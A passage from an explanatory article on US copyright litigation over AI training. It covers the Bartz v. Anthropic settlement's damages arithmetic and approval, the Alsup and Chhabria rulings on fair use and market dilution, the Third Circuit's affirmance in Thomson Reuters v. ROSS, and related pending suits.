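| Average award per work | Total |
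|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum without wilfulness) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

The settlement cost about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages but only 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Even a good chance of winning would not have made a trial attractive. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of losing, an average award of about $6,200 per work would have made its expected loss equal to the settlement. If it had a 10% chance of losing, the average award would have had to be about $31,000, roughly a fifth of the maximum.

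Anthropic's potential liability looked larger in the summer of 2025, before the list was final. The company spoke of "hundreds of billions of dollars", and five million works at $150,000 each would have come to $750 billion. It also feared that appealing a loss would require a bond large enough to destroy the company. Alsup called this a "doomsday calculation" and kept the trial date of 1 December. The parties settled about two weeks later.

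### Approval, payments and appeals

Alsup gave the $1.5 billion settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). She overruled all 53 objections, including complaints that the price was too low (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

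Charles Graeber, one of the original plaintiffs, told NPR he was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had won a meaningful sum, but he hesitated to call the outcome a complete victory (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

Several people or firms have appealed the final settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). One dispute is about lawyers' pay. Martínez-Olguín awarded the authors' lead lawyers roughly $101.5 million, about 7% of the settlement (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). Two other firms that had worked on the settlement received nothing from that award and appealed (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

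Anthropic is paying in four instalments, from October 2025 to September 2027. In November 2026 the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced that the first payments to authors and publishers would go out in the week of 23 November. They would cover about 70% of each award, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's last instalment.

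## Market harm, reception and later court rulings

The settlement compensated authors for pirated downloads and left Alsup's ruling on training in place. Within two days of the ruling, another judge on the same court rejected part of its reasoning. The two judges disagreed mainly about the fourth fair use factor, the effect of training on the market for the books.

### Why Alsup found no market harm from training

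Because the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, they argued that training would harm them in two other ways.

The authors' first claim of market harm was that models trained on their books would cause an explosion of rival works, such as other accounts of the same events and other well-written novels. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup assumed that they were right but ruled that it made no difference. He compared their complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competitors. Citing *Sega*, he wrote that the Copyright Act exists to advance original writing and does not protect authors from competition. Sales data would not have helped the authors, because he had already assumed the rival works would appear and ruled that the law does not count this kind of harm.

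The second alleged harm was lost licence fees. Anthropic said negotiating with so many rightsholders would cost more than the licences were worth, so it would stop negotiating or stop developing the technology. The authors said a licensing market was emerging, and the record included a deal between another large technology company and a major publisher. Alsup assumed such a market could develop, but held that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". He distinguished *Texaco*, where publishers were already selling photocopying licences, because those publishers had lost something copyright reserved to them.

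Any rule about whether lost licence fees count as market harm risks being circular. If they always counted, copyright owners would always win on this point, because they could have charged any copier a fee. Alsup instead excluded fees for fair uses, which requires a court to know whether a use is fair before it can assess the harm. His view of licensing therefore depended almost entirely on his earlier finding that training was transformative.

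### Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory

On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights. After the matter reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta trained on books from LibGen instead.

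Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. But he thought the fourth factor mattered more than the first, and he accused Alsup of "brushing aside" the harm to authors. He rejected Alsup's comparison to teaching children to write, saying it is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time, and that the comparison did not justify "blowing off the most important factor".

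His alternative was market dilution, the theory that a flood of machine-written works can harm the market for the books used in training even if none of those works infringes. Readers can buy a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, and large numbers of such books could also keep readers from noticing the ones people wrote.

Chhabria expected the harm to vary by work and author. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some. He considered news articles and gardening guides vulnerable because readers mostly want the information. Agatha Christie's sales were probably safe, but machine-written books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough to keep writing.

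He also said that a court should compare a model trained on copyrighted books with one trained without them, and count only the difference as harm from the copying. The model trained without them might still write many competing books, though presumably worse ones.

### Does competition from non-infringing books count?

Meta and a group of law professors replied that copyright does not protect authors from lawful competition. The legal scholar Matthew Sag had made a similar argument in a law review article. On this view, the effect of a model's output counts as market harm in a fair use analysis only if the output itself infringes.

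Meta relied on the same passage of *Sega* that Alsup had cited. Chhabria thought *Sega* was different because the copier's own games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code. He reasoned that language models do benefit from authors' expression, because they learn from word choice, word order and syntax. Alsup had stressed that nobody owns methods of storytelling, so the two judges disagreed partly about what a model learns from a book.

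Chhabria also explained why dilution had never decided an earlier case. He said those cases usually compared one book or picture with another, and a single similar work can do little damage. Google's book search showed users parts of existing books but could not write new ones.

The Mass Law Blog objected that Chhabria's dilution theory has no counterpart in the copyright statute or earlier case law. The criticism is stronger on case law than on the statute, which requires courts to consider "the effect of the use" on the market without limiting that effect to infringing substitutes. Still, the theory would give authors some control over competition that they now lack. A novelist cannot stop a publisher from hiring a thousand writers who have studied her books, however many sales she loses. Chhabria's best answer is that those writers can study her books without copying them, whereas Meta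 copied the books it used and so needed a fair use defense.

### Why Meta still won

Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. They had not mentioned it in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly cited reports of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon", while Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books.

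The judge said the authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with theirs, how many sales they would lose, or how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted work. He said his decision meant only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and had not developed the evidence for the right argument. The case was not a class action, so the decision bound only the thirteen plaintiffs.

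This makes the dilution theory weaker as precedent than its prominence suggests. Meta would have won whether or not the law recognizes dilution as a harm, so Chhabria's endorsement of the theory is arguably dictum. Alsup's rejection of it was part of the reasoning for his result, because he had assumed that AI training would lead to a surge of competing works. Still, an author who argued dilution with good sales evidence would have a chance before Chhabria but none before Alsup.

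The authors' other theories of harm also failed. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. On licensing, Chhabria agreed with Alsup. He called a market for training licences irrelevant because lost fees for a transformative use do not count as harm, reasoning that counting them would make the argument circular.

### Meta's pirated downloads

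Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from pirate libraries. Chhabria accepted that downloading was a different use from training, but held that a court must judge the downloading by its ultimate purpose. Because he found the training transformative, he found the downloads transformative too. He wrote that saying piracy cannot be fair use "begs the question", because whether the copying was unlawful depends on the fair use test.

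He gave the example of a researcher who downloads pirated books solely to write an article about pirate libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use. He admitted that Meta could have got its books elsewhere more easily than the researcher could. But he thought a few missed sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative purpose.

Chhabria treated the source of the books as relevant. Meta's downloads would have counted against it if they had helped the pirate sites, for example by earning them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. They also alleged that Meta's BitTorrent software had uploaded pieces of books to other users while downloading. He left that claim in the case because distributing a book is a separate infringement from copying it.

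Chhabria's ruling differs from Alsup's partly because the facts were different. All the downloads that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs identified were meant for training or for preparing it, whereas Anthropic had kept books it did not plan to train on. But the judges also reasoned differently. A company that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it would probably have a defence under Chhabria's reasoning but would lose under Alsup's dictum.

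### The Copyright Office and an experiment with readers

The US Copyright Office had taken a position on both kinds of market harm before either judge ruled. In the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, it said that the speed and scale of AI output could seriously dilute the market for works like those in the training data, though it acknowledged that this argument was untested. It also thought that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences are available or likely to become so. Neither judge accepted this second argument. The Office advises Congress and the courts on copyright, but its views do not bind judges.

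In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether machine-written prose could compete with human writing. They asked both writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes and the models ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

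When the researchers only prompted the models, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with odds ratios of 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality (a ratio below 1 favours the human writers). The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. After that, the experts preferred the fine-tuned model's passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

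The experiment is better evidence about Chhabria's theory than the press reports in *Kadrey*, because it compares output with and without extra training on an author's books. But readers judged short passages and did not buy anything, so the experiment cannot show how many sales an author would lose. Its results also apply more to models tuned to imitate one writer than to the general training Alsup considered. Chhabria suggested that building a model specifically to write competing works could be less transformative than building a general-purpose one.

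### How people received the ruling

Anthropic welcomed Alsup's finding that training was transformative. The Authors Guild rejected his comparison with human readers, and authors and publishers could still point to the coming trial over piracy. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work, called Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

*Kadrey* gave authors a more promising argument even though they lost. The Publishers Weekly headline, *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge*, reflected the reaction in the book trade. The Association of American Publishers and the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, had filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs in that case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had supported Meta.

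### How much the ruling counts as precedent

Alsup's order was the first substantive US ruling on whether training a generative model is fair use. Judge Bibas had ruled on AI training in *Ross* four months earlier, but ROSS Intelligence's tool did not generate text. According to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), that ruling revised an earlier one in which Bibas had denied summary judgment on fair use.

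A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, as *Kadrey* quickly showed, but they may follow Alsup's reasoning if they find it persuasive. Because Anthropic settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed his ruling on training, and the appeals over the settlement and lawyers' fees do not challenge it.

Both California judges ruled for the developer on training. They agreed that training was transformative and that lost fees for training licences did not count as market harm. But they disagreed about market dilution, which could decide a case in which the authors have better evidence, so the two decisions are less of a joint victory for AI companies than their results suggest.

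### The Third Circuit rules in *Ross*

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use came from the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On 29 September 2026 the court upheld Bibas's decision against ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

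ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, by answering plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor used thousands of Thomson Reuters' headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Bibas found that the contractor had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could find that it hadn't copied them.

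ROSS was openly trying to replace Westlaw. It compared the two services in advertisements and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched.

ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". So keeping the training text away from users is not enough by itself to establish fair use. Alsup relied heavily on the absence of copied text in Claude's output, but he also found that training served a very different purpose from reading, and ROSS could not show such a difference.

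*Ross* is in tension with Alsup's ruling on whether copying must be necessary. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, and Brinsa quotes the court's response: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Alsup, by contrast, excused copying that Anthropic could have avoided by spending more. Anthropic could answer that it needed an enormous amount of text and put it to a far more transformative use than ROSS did. But an author could cite *Ross* against a developer that copied her book mainly because copying was cheaper than the alternatives.

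The case helps authors less on licensing. Bibas had found harm to a potential market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. This finding conflicts less with the two California rulings than it seems to, because Bibas did not consider ROSS's use transformative and Chhabria's rule excludes only fees for transformative uses. On appeal, Brinsa writes, the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. A court can find that kind of substitution without deciding whether lost training licence fees count as market harm, but it would be harder to prove against a general-purpose chatbot.

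Two advocacy groups responded very differently to the decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, treated it as a warning to companies like Anthropic. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called it a disservice to fair use and said the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

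The warning is plausible for an AI product that does the same job as its training material, but much weaker for a model that performs many unrelated tasks. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected others to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

### The music publishers and OpenAI cases

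Music publishers are suing Anthropic in the same California court over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from using the lyrics while the suit continued, and further hearings were due in October 2026. The publishers allege that Claude has reproduced lyrics for users. If they prove it, Anthropic cannot rely on the concession about outputs that the book authors made to Alsup.

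In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI by authors, newspapers and others. *The New York Times* alleges that ChatGPT has reproduced its articles nearly word for word. In October 2025 Stein allowed authors to proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. He has to follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court that decided both *Google Books* and *Texaco*. OpenAI can cite *Google Books* to defend copying whole works for a new purpose, and the plaintiffs can cite *Texaco* to argue that lost licence fees count as market harm.
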